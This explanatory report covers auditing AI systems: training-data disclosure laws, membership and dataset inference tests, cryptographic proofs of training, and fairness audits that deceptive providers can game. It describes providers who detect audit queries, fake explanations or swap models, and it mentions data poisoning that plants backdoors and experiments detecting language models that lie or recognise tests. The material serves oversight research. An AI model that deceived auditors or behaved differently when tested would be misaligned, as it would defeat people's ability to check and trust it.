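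Full lists may also be impossible to produce. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that developers could not comply with a separate bill requiring them to identify copyrighted works in their training data, because the information often does not exist. The objection is much weaker against the laws already in effect, which do not require developers to identify individual works. A developer that kept its crawling records could list the domains it copied most.

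In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of its training data. Some evidence suggests that openness can help attackers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web addresses to control 0.01% of the images in a public dataset similar to LAION-5B. Anyone who later downloaded the images would have received whatever the researchers had put at those addresses. But that attack relies on a published list of links that other people will download from later. Naming the main sites a company has already copied reveals much less, and the company could show the full list to auditors in confidence.

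### Enforcement and litigation in late 2026

California's law has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force.

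Since August 2025, the EU has required companies to publish a summary of the training data for new models. Companies have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. The AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the office will check whether companies have filled in the summary form correctly, not whether a model's training data included a specific work. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator with a summary that nobody has compared with its data.

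### From disclosure to verified claim

A disclosure is verified only when someone outside the company has tested it against evidence. So far, lawsuits have sometimes done this better than disclosure laws. Johnston notes that litigation revealed Anthropic's use of pirated book collections, including Books3 and Library Genesis, while the company says in its California filing only that the data "may include" material covered by other people's rights. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they usually cover only the data in dispute.

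An auditor would need much more than OpenAI's European summary to verify even one of its entries. OpenAI says that it filtered out domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using a US government list of piracy sites "as a signal". Because OpenAI may not have removed every site on that list, the auditor would first have to ask which domains it removed, and then search the filtered data for them. The auditor would also need evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on those files and no others, which statistical and cryptographic tests may help provide. If every check succeeded, the auditor could confirm that OpenAI had removed the domains, but the same pirated books might still be in the data if another site had copied them.

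## Testing and proving what a model was trained on

People who suspect that a company trained a model on a particular text can look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. The usual method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models usually predict their training text better than similar text they weren't trained on.

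To test a document, an auditor runs it through the model and records the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and it is low when the model predicts the document well. In the simplest version of the test, the auditor flags every document whose loss is below a chosen threshold. This takes grey-box access, because the auditor needs the probabilities as well as the model's answers.

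The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, and the developer trained on 100 of them. A test with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 20 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900. Only 17% of the flagged documents were in the training data, even though the false positive rate is just 1%. If the developer had trained on 5,000 of the documents, the same test would flag 1,000 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 95% of the flagged documents would be in the training data.

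Some items have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them, because they are easy to predict. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, measured this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the losses of training images and unused images overlapped by 45% even at the noise level that separated them best. Joseph and Hoshen's improved test compares an image's loss at one noise level with its loss at neighbouring levels. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 62.3% of the training images, about twice as many as the best earlier method they tried. On the more varied Tiny ImageNet, it identified only 12.3%.

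### The missing comparison

Joseph and Hoshen could calculate these rates because they knew which images each model's developers had used. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an auditor therefore cannot establish the false positive rate.

Their argument starts from the false positive rate for an accusation about one document, which is the probability that the test would flag the document if the developer had trained the model in the same way but without it. To estimate this rate, an auditor would have to train many models without the document and count how often the test flags it anyway. Researchers can do this with small models, but an outsider investigating a large commercial model doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training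 procedure, and could rarely afford to train even one such model.

Auditors usually measure errors on other documents instead, such as news articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, which can make them harder for the model to predict and make the older articles look like training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured such errors on the open model OLMo 2. The test wrongly identified a set of 13 scientific papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials when the comparison documents were posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

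Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the difference but limits the auditor to articles from a short period. The company may also have copied the news site long before that date. None of the tested articles would then be in the training data, even if the company had used thousands of older ones.

Another proposed test compares how well a model predicts a published work with how well it predicts drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer that removed every passage of the books from its data would still train its model on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The model would therefore predict the published text better than the Osborne version, and an auditor using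 the test would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

Membership tests may often be right, but nobody can say how often they are wrong about a given work in a given commercial model. An accused company can therefore always offer another explanation for the result.

### Near-duplicates

An auditor who can afford to train comparison models may still choose the wrong comparison. Web data are full of near-duplicates, such as a news agency's story that several newspapers print with small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, therefore distinguish four cases, in which the training data contain only the exact article, only near-duplicates of it, both, or neither. The ordinary test compares the case with only the exact article to the case with neither, and ignores the possibility that the developer used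 only near-duplicates.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on news stories from the CC-News dataset, randomly including or omitting each test article. They set the test's threshold to give 1% false positives when no near-duplicates were present. When the training data contained near-duplicates of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time. On Wikipedia text from WikiText-103, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. In both datasets, the rate for texts without near-duplicates stayed close to the intended 1%.

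The overall error rate depends on how common near-duplicates are. If a tenth of the unused documents had near-duplicates in the training data and the CC-News rates applied, the false positive rate would be about 11%. An auditor testing 9,900 unused documents would then get nearly 1,100 false alarms instead of 99.

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this did not solve the problem. The researchers deleted texts at least 80% similar by their measure and retrained the model. The less similar copies that remained still caused false positive rates of 92% to 99% when the intended rate was 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original caused a rate of only 10%. A stricter threshold for the test cut the worst false positive rate from 88% to 5%, but it also cut the share of used articles that the test caught, from 34% to zero for articles without near-duplicates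 and from 99% to 17% for articles with them.

The test was much better at detecting that the model had learned from some version of a story, with an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). That may be enough for a news agency that owns every version. A newspaper that bans crawlers has a harder case, because the company could have obtained the same story from another paper with a licence. These experiments used fine-tuning, which often leaves stronger traces than the original training, so the exact rates may not apply to a large commercial model.

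### Testing whole collections

Copyright holders often own many works, and weak evidence from each can add up. Dataset inference combines this evidence to test whether a developer used a whole collection. The auditor scores the suspect works and similar works that the developer certainly didn't use, then checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) tested this on four models that generate sound or music. Tests of single clips did little better than chance on three of them. The combined test detected use of the training data in all four, but it needed 20 samples for the model with the smallest training set, 300 for two others and 900 for the last. A record company has that many recordings, but most individual artists don't.

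The two sets of works must come from the same distribution, meaning they differ only by chance apart from their use in training. Proboszcz and colleagues met this condition by taking unused clips from the test data that the models' developers had set aside. Many developers don't publish such a set, and an outsider who assembles one from newer or unpublished works faces the same objections as before.

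In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Niu, Ge and Huang give a mathematical guarantee for this kind of test and state what it requires. They divide a long document into chunks, score each chunk in several ways and combine the scores so that a few revealing passages can count heavily. They then rank the document against others known to be absent from the training data. With 99 such documents, a suspect document that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible. A second test compares the scores of a whole collection with those of the documents known to be absent. A third step selects the documents most likely to have been in the training data, while keeping the expected share of wrong selections below a chosen limit.

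The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that before anyone looks at the scores, an unused suspect document must be as likely as any comparison document to take any place in the ranking. The auditor also needs some documents known to be used and some known to be unused, to decide how much weight to give each score. With the limit on wrong picks set at 10%, the results were as follows.

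| Documents and model | Used documents caught at a 1% false positive rate | Collections flagged when half their documents were in the training data | Used documents picked out of those collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic text, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

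An auditor could therefore be fairly sure that a developer had used a publisher's papers but still be unable to name most of them. The share of wrong picks stayed under the 10% limit in the main experiments, but exceeded it in one check on the medical data, when the comparison set contained too many long answers and few of the suspect records had been in the training data.

Niu and colleagues also prove that when exchangeability holds only approximately, the error rate can rise by as much as the size of the departure, which nobody can measure directly in a real dispute. Their additional test on books illustrates the risk because it treats books published by 2021 as used in training and books from 2023 as unused, the kind of comparison across time that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Near-duplicates can also break the assumption, since a published article may have copies across the web while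 an unpublished one in the comparison set has none.

A court may also want to know how much of a collection a company used for training, because US fair-use law considers the amount taken. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this fraction from the suspect collection alone, without a set of data known not to have been used in training.

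### Marks planted before release

Data owners who prepare before publishing can avoid most of the problems with comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After a company releases a model, the site checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with the other numbers the site could have chosen. If the company never trained the model on the article, the real number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. The site needs no comparison model because it chose the number at random. The number must mean nothing to readers, or people might repeat it elsewhere.

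*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to computer code, where a string of random characters would be easy to spot and delete. The software renames a variable, for example from "task" to "thread", without changing what the program does. It prepares many versions with different names, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. Later, the auditor ranks all the versions by loss and adds up the published versions' ranks across the author's files.

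Suppose there are 20 marks, each with ten versions. If the developer did not use the code, each rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, and the ranks add up to 110 on average. A total of 88 or less would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the auditor could use 88 as the threshold. Qu and colleagues tested the method on code models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. With false accusations limited to 5%, it detected over 90% of the marked repositories (project folders) used in training, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method.

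The auditor needs the model's output probabilities, which Qu and colleagues suggest a court could order a company to provide. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a related test that needs only the model's answers. It checks whether a model was fine-tuned on text that the owner had watermarked by slightly shifting the choice of words. All such marks can fail if a company rewrites the data before training, for instance by renaming every variable. Other programmers also often copy public code along with its marks, so a positive result shows that the company used the marked version, but the company may have got it from someone else's copy.

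According to Zhang and colleagues, owners of unmarked works have one other sound option, which is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. Several sentences are very unlikely to match by chance. But models reproduce only some of their training text, so a failed attempt proves little.

### Records and proofs from the developer

A cooperative developer can supply stronger evidence if it prepares before training starts. One way is to keep records that let someone else repeat parts of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls these records a training transcript. The transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

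A verifier chooses a few intervals, retrains the model from the checkpoint at the start of each and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be very close, though hardware causes small differences between runs. The verifier can check the other intervals with a test that needs less computation. A model's advantage on a piece of text is usually greatest just after training on it and then fades, so the verifier can check whether the advantage jumps when the developer says it used the text. A dishonest developer might also work backwards from the finished weights and invent data or starting values that lead to them. To prevent this, the protocol requires developers to fix the data order and the random starting values in advance.

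Choi and colleagues accept that their method will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that a small hidden addition could be enough to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model's weights. For each update, software running alongside the training stores short fingerprints of the data batch and of the model's state before and after. The software signs the records and links them in a chain, so that changing one breaks the links after it. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result. Later, a verifier checks that the chain begins with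 the agreed starting weights, has no breaks and ends with the released model.

A verifier who repeats 1% of the updates would have a 99% chance of missing a single false one, but a less than 1% chance of missing all of 500 false ones. In experiments, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap data in amounts large enough to poison a model. Because the chain covers all the updates, a verifier can also search it to confirm that a document was not in the training data. The search relies on fingerprints of the exact text, so it could miss a reworded copy.

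The system protects against a dishonest developer only if the developer can't tamper with the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the software's code to make tampering difficult, and they describe this protection as an engineering assumption. They also present a version with stronger cryptography, but chose the disguised software because it is faster.

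Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove how a model was trained without revealing the data. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the model, which are short codes that fix a file's contents while keeping them secret. The developer then proves that the declared training procedure turns the committed data into the committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for a method based on decision trees, lists three requirements: an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, nobody can produce one without having data and a model that fit the claim, and the proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

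Proving every calculation in the training of a large language model would be extremely slow, so researchers have started with fine-tuning (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). In fine-tuning, a developer can leave the original weights fixed and train only a small added set called an adapter. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) commit to the data along with its sources, licences and processing. They prove each update and combine the proofs into one. At their speeds, proving 1,000 updates would take roughly five to nine hours, while checking the final proof takes a fraction of a second. Their method uses simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

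| Method | Cost | Tried on | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | As little as 1.3% extra computation | GPT-2, and Pythia models including one with 1 billion parameters | Inclusion of most of the listed data; weak evidence of exclusion |
| Training witness (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Models of up to 2.02 billion parameters | Inclusion and exclusion |
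| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update; proof of 4 to 6 megabytes | Small adapters for language models | Inclusion and exclusion, for fine-tuning data only |

A developer can also commit to its data now and answer questions about it later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors choose a calculation and the developer proves the answer. An auditor could use it to check whether any committed document contains a certain passage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only the loss that a secret model has on given texts. This would stop a company from giving false scores to someone running a membership test, but the test would be no better at distinguishing training data from near-duplicates.

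None of these proofs can show that the data are what the developer says they are. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on proofs of training generally assumes that the committed data are authentic, which other evidence must establish. If a supplier labelled pirated books as licensed, the developer could produce a valid proof containing the wrong licences.

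### Disproving use

A company accused of training on a dataset may need to show that it did not. A negative result from a membership test is weak evidence of this, since a test that detects 20% of used documents misses the other 80%. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) tests for absence directly by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the tokens of a text. The test worked on all the datasets and models its developers tried, but it requires one model that is known not to have learned from the text. For a popular work, finding such a model may be as hard as proving the company's claim in the first place.

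A company can also plausibly deny having trained on an item that it did use. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can efficiently construct a "Proof-of-Repudiation", a training record that leaves out the disputed item but still leads to nearly the same model. This works because different training examples can change a model's weights in almost the same way, so an auditor can't tell from the finished weights which record is true. Choi and colleagues report that their rule on fixing the data order in advance defeats such forged records, but it can't help if the company made no such commitment.

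A company can also hide its use of data during training. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) considers a developer who takes private conversations between doctors and patients from an online clinic, then claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. The developer transfers the knowledge to a second model whose style matches the ChatGPT text. In the paper's experiments, standard tests then made the stolen conversations look less like training data than the ChatGPT conversations.

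### Models that already exist

Most of the stronger methods are of little use for a model that is already trained. An owner can't add marks to copies that others took years ago. *OriginBlame* (2026), a tool that tracks where each record in a dataset came from, can't add this history to existing datasets. A developer that saved its data and checkpoints could let a verifier repeat parts of the training, but without commitments made before training, the verifier would find it much harder to rule out an invented record. The developer would have to rerun the training to create a training witness or a full zero-knowledge proof.

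The remaining option is to test the finished model. These tests work best when the auditor is looking for fine-tuning data and also has the model from before fine-tuning. Joseph and Hoshen subtracted each image's loss under the original image generator from its loss under the fine-tuned one, which removes most of the effect of how easy the image is to model. On one collection of photographs, this method identified 98.5% of the images used in fine-tuning, with a false positive rate of 1%.

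The vendor of the hiring software could start keeping verifiable records the next time it trains the ranking system on past applications, and use them to show that it left out the CVs of people who refused permission. Those records would not cover the language model's original training, which might have included the same people's CVs.

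## What can be inferred from a system's answers alone

An auditor with black-box access can't find out much about a system's training data, but can measure how the system treats people. To audit hiring software, the auditor could send in CVs from men and women and compare how often it recommends an interview for each group. The difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. Even if the vendor is honest, the result will contain sampling error, because a different set of CVs would give a slightly different gap.

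Suppose the software accepts about half of all applicants, and the auditor sends n CVs, half from each group. Each group's acceptance rate then has a variance of 0.25 divided by n/2, which is 0.5/n. Adding the two variances gives 1/n for the gap between the rates, so the gap's standard error (the typical size of the error) is 1/√n. With 100 CVs, that is ten percentage points. Even if the software treated both groups equally, the auditor would see a gap of more than ten points in about a third of such audits.

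The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of two points requires about 9,600 CVs if the groups are equal in size, and a margin of one point requires four times as many. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives the general rule that the number of random queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. Unequal groups require more CVs. If only a tenth of the CVs come from one group, a two-point margin requires about 26,700.

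Auditors can precisely measure the effect of the name alone by sending each CV twice with only the name changed. If the software treats the two copies differently in 4% of pairs, about 380 pairs are enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. But this test would miss a gap between men and women that arises because the software marks down career breaks, which more women than men have on their CVs.

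### Rare failures

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. If all the tests succeed, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above three in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a system that people use a million times a day would fail about ten times a day.

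The 3/n bound also requires tests that are independent and resemble real use. Sending 300,000 slightly reworded copies of one CV would not produce independent tests. For the second condition, suppose one in 100 real CVs has a two-column layout, and the software misreads one in 1,000 of these but no others. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, but an auditor who sends only single-column CVs will never see a failure. An auditor who suspected the layout could send 3,000 two-column CVs and have a 95% chance of finding the problem. Complaints and logs, if the auditor can get them, could help identify which inputs to test.

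### Auditees that recognise an audit

These calculations assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators could therefore learn little from their searches about how many scam advertisements remained.

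A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. If the auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, the company can hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups by changing two answers, because two people are 1% of 200. Hiding ten points takes 20 changed answers. The auditor's margin of error with 400 queries is about ten points, so a change of one or two points would not stand out.

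A company that supplies the test data can give honest answers and still mislead the auditor. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study a company that gives the auditor only a selected part of its dataset. The auditor compares two groups by dividing the lower acceptance rate by the higher one, and under many rules a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Suppose the true rates are 30% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.6. By leaving out some rejected women and some accepted men, the company can produce a sample with rates of 36% and 45%, which just reaches 0.8.

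Lafargue and colleagues propose that a supervisory authority use the full dataset to test whether the sample could have been drawn from it by chance. In this example, a sample of 100 women and 100 men would probably pass, since random samples of that size often differ by five or six points. With 1,000 of each, the same differences would be far too large to be due to chance. The authority needs the company's full records for this check and has to trust that they are complete.

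### Explanations that hide the real reason

Some companies explain their decisions, which may tell an auditor more than a yes or no but can also mislead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) is named for the practice of giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness, and it shows how a company could do this with explanations. The paper's software searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a complex model but have a smaller gap between groups. The company can then present the fairest-looking list as its explanation.

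One test used a model that predicted from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people who would receive the explanation, the model's predictions had a gap of 13 points between men and women. The best list of rules for explaining the model matched 91% of its decisions but had a gap of under six points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the gap was 17 points in the model and eight in the best list, which matched only 75% of the model's decisions.

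An auditor who can query the model could compare its decisions with the rules the company gives to explain them. If the rules show a smaller gap between groups than the decisions do, the two must disagree often enough to account for the difference, and the disagreements must affect the groups unequally. However, the company could truthfully reply that no short list of rules can fully describe a complex model. Explanations for one person are even easier to fake. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, the software found rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between groups among people similar to her.

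Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that hides discrimination behind a false explanation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their shoes. They prove that a user who receives one decision with one explanation can't tell whether the company used a forbidden feature such as race, even if she can check that the explanation fits her details and the decision. There is always a rule based only on permitted features that would give her the same decision, and the company can explain that rule instead of the real one.

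If two people match on every permitted feature but get different decisions from a company's model, this proves that the company used a forbidden feature and that any explanation citing only permitted ones is false. Le Merrer and Trédan show that such a pair must exist if the model uses forbidden features, but that finding it could require trying every possible input.

In an experiment with 30 neural networks trained on German credit records, replacing four sensitive features of a real applicant with those of another changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only the feature that recorded sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need to test about 70 pairs in the first case and 1,100 in the second for a 95% chance of finding a contradiction, meaning two applications that differ only in the replaced features but get different decisions. A regulator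 could test that many pairs unless the company limits the number of queries, but someone with a single rejected loan application could not.

### Models that change after the audit

A company can also answer every question honestly, pass the audit and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays accurate for any replacement the company could make without contradicting its earlier answers. They assume the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, what the population of applicants looks like and which group each applicant belongs to.

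Random sampling can be accurate on the day of the audit without being manipulation-proof. If an auditor checks a random 1,000 of 2,000 male applicants, a company with a flexible enough model can later change its decisions on the other 1,000. This could move the men's acceptance rate, and therefore the gap, by up to 50 percentage points.

Choosing queries carefully helps if the model is simple. If the auditor knows that the software accepts everyone above some score between 1 and 1,000, they can find the cut-off with about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. The company then can't change any other decision without contradicting an answer it has already given. Yan and Zhang describe a method of choosing queries that no other deterministic method can beat in the worst case. It requires too much computation to be practical, so they also give a faster randomised method that needs only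 somewhat more queries.

The advantage of choosing queries carefully over sampling at random disappears for very flexible models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company never contradicts an audited answer, but that its model can give any combination of answers to the remaining inputs. The paper proves that no way of choosing queries then beats random sampling, and that only the share of each group that the auditor checks matters.

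For example, an auditor might check a company's software on ten of 100 men and ten of 100 women. If the software accepts five of each, the measured gap in acceptance rates is zero. The company could later accept all 90 remaining men and reject all 90 remaining women, making the overall acceptance rates 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 percentage points in favour of men. Doing the reverse would produce a gap of 90 points in favour of women. The audit therefore reduces the range of possible gaps from 200 points to 180.

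This is an extreme case, because no company would want software that accepted or rejected people by sex alone. Godinot and colleagues also prove a weaker version of the result for models that can match any set of audited answers and remain fairly accurate on other inputs. They then test four common types of model on three datasets, checking 10% of each dataset. Models tuned for accuracy were easy to audit on the two larger datasets. But a company could usually choose settings that made its model much harder to audit while losing less than 1% in accuracy. That figure is for the most accurate model available with those settings, so an unfair replacement might lose more accuracy.

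In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness a company can always add after a limited audit. They assume a fixed list of people and a company that can change any decision the auditor hasn't checked. Suppose a company accepts 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of ten points. It could widen the gap by accepting the 400 rejected men and rejecting the 500 accepted women. Even if the auditor has 400 queries and uses them all on these 900 people, the company can still change the other 500 decisions and raise the gap to 60 points. In experiments with ordinary models, which can't produce every combination of answers, the company could add less unfairness than the theory allows.

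### Private answers and secret queries

An auditor who already knows some correct answers can check whether the company's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor will treat as plausible. The company can then give answers that look both fair and plausible, as long as such answers exist. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for the check, because the company can see it too.

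One proposal is for auditors to collect correct answers privately and flag a company whose answers contain too many errors. In experiments, companies could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points before the auditor noticed. More queries solved this problem for one easy task, deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In harder tasks, some unfairness remained hidden even with 5,000 queries, because the auditor had to tolerate the many mistakes that honest models also made. Hiring would be a difficult case, since people disagree about who should get an interview and nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed.

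The auditor can also hide which answers matter. The simplest way is to pose as an ordinary user, although a company may notice thousands of similar queries from one source. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol is for a regulator that can make a company cooperate. The two agree on a large set of test cases, and the company commits to its answers to all of them. The regulator then retrieves a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone looks up. A dishonest company therefore has to falsify answers across the whole set to be sure of deceiving the regulator.

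The regulator also needs a few cases for which it knows the system's real answers, perhaps because it sent them through the public service. If the company has changed one of these answers, the regulator can prove it. On data about reoffending, where the company tried to hide half of a 16-point racial gap, 50 such cases raised the chance of detection from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. On hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

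These gains may be overstated. The calculations compare a company that removes half of the gap in an ordinary audit with one that removes all of it under the new protocol. A company willing to risk failing could change fewer answers, which would make it harder to catch. The company also knows the full set of test cases, so it could treat those cases fairly and other people unfairly.

### Commitment to one model

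A company can rule out switching models after an audit by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its model beforehand. As with training data, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. The company can then give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passed the audit, and attach a proof to each later decision showing that the same model made it. With this scheme, the results on flexible models would not apply, because a company that switched models could no longer produce valid proofs.

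Cryptographic proofs of a model's fairness require a lot of computation. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, using the model's weights and summary information about its inputs. Many language models have billions of parameters. Someone also has to check the proofs that come with later decisions, and a rejected applicant may not have the software or a reason to check them.

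A valid proof can certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sees the auditor's test data before committing. The company then invents training data to produce a model that does well on the test but badly elsewhere. In one experiment, such a model was more than 99% accurate on the test data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes the paper examines were at least partly open to this attack, some because they rely on public test data.

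One remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor tests it on fresh data that are independent of the model and its training data. The auditor can't safely reuse data that the company has learned during an audit. If the test cases also resemble real use and the company proves that its later decisions come from the committed model, the auditor can rely on the calculations that assume an honest auditee. A two-point margin would still require about 9,600 queries.

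### Which assumptions hold for real companies

Most of these results apply to pre-release testing, deployment and later updates. The work on selected samples also applies to data collection and preparation. The table gives an assessment of how well the main assumptions fit companies that sell or use AI systems.

| Assumption | How well it holds | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries resemble real use | Reasonably, if the auditor can sample from logs; poorly for most outsiders | Testing, deployment |
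| The company can recognise audit queries | Often, when a regulator announces an audit; less often when testers pose as users | Testing, deployment |
| A user sees only one decision and its explanation | Usually, for job and loan applicants; not for a regulator | Deployment |
| The company never contradicts an audited answer | Not reliably; ordinary updates change answers, and some chatbots vary theirs at random | Deployment, updates |
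| The model can give any combination of answers | Only approximately; large models come closer, but the company also needs accuracy | Updates |
| The auditor has correct answers the company hasn't seen | Plausible for checkable facts; doubtful for hiring | Testing, deployment |
| The company proves which model made each decision | Possible for smaller models; very costly for large language models | Testing, deployment, updates |

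The assumption about updates matters even for honest companies. If the vendor improves its ranking software every month, some audited answers will change for good reasons, so a changed answer doesn't prove deception. A commitment covers only one version, so the vendor would have to make a new commitment for each update, and the auditor would have to test each new version.

Most of the theory concerns systems that answer yes or no, with demographic parity as the measure of fairness. Godinot and colleagues expect their 2026 protocol to work for other measures if auditors can calculate how much one changed answer affects the result. This calculation is straightforward for acceptance rates but much harder for the quality of a chatbot's medical advice, because one wrong answer may matter more than many good ones.

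## Experiments on auditors' access and on models that recognise tests

Proofs about black-box audits show where an auditor must fail, but not how much a little more access would help or whether extra queries would help just as much. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured both effects in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), using three simulated audits. One estimates a fairness gap, one looks for falsified answers, and one tries to detect when language models lie.

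Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns the task from examples with known answers and then predicts the answers for new ones. The researchers varied the probe's access to the model, its data and its compute. The lowest level of access is the model's answer alone. Higher levels add the score or probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of the hidden layers (those between input and output), one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

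| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers | 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
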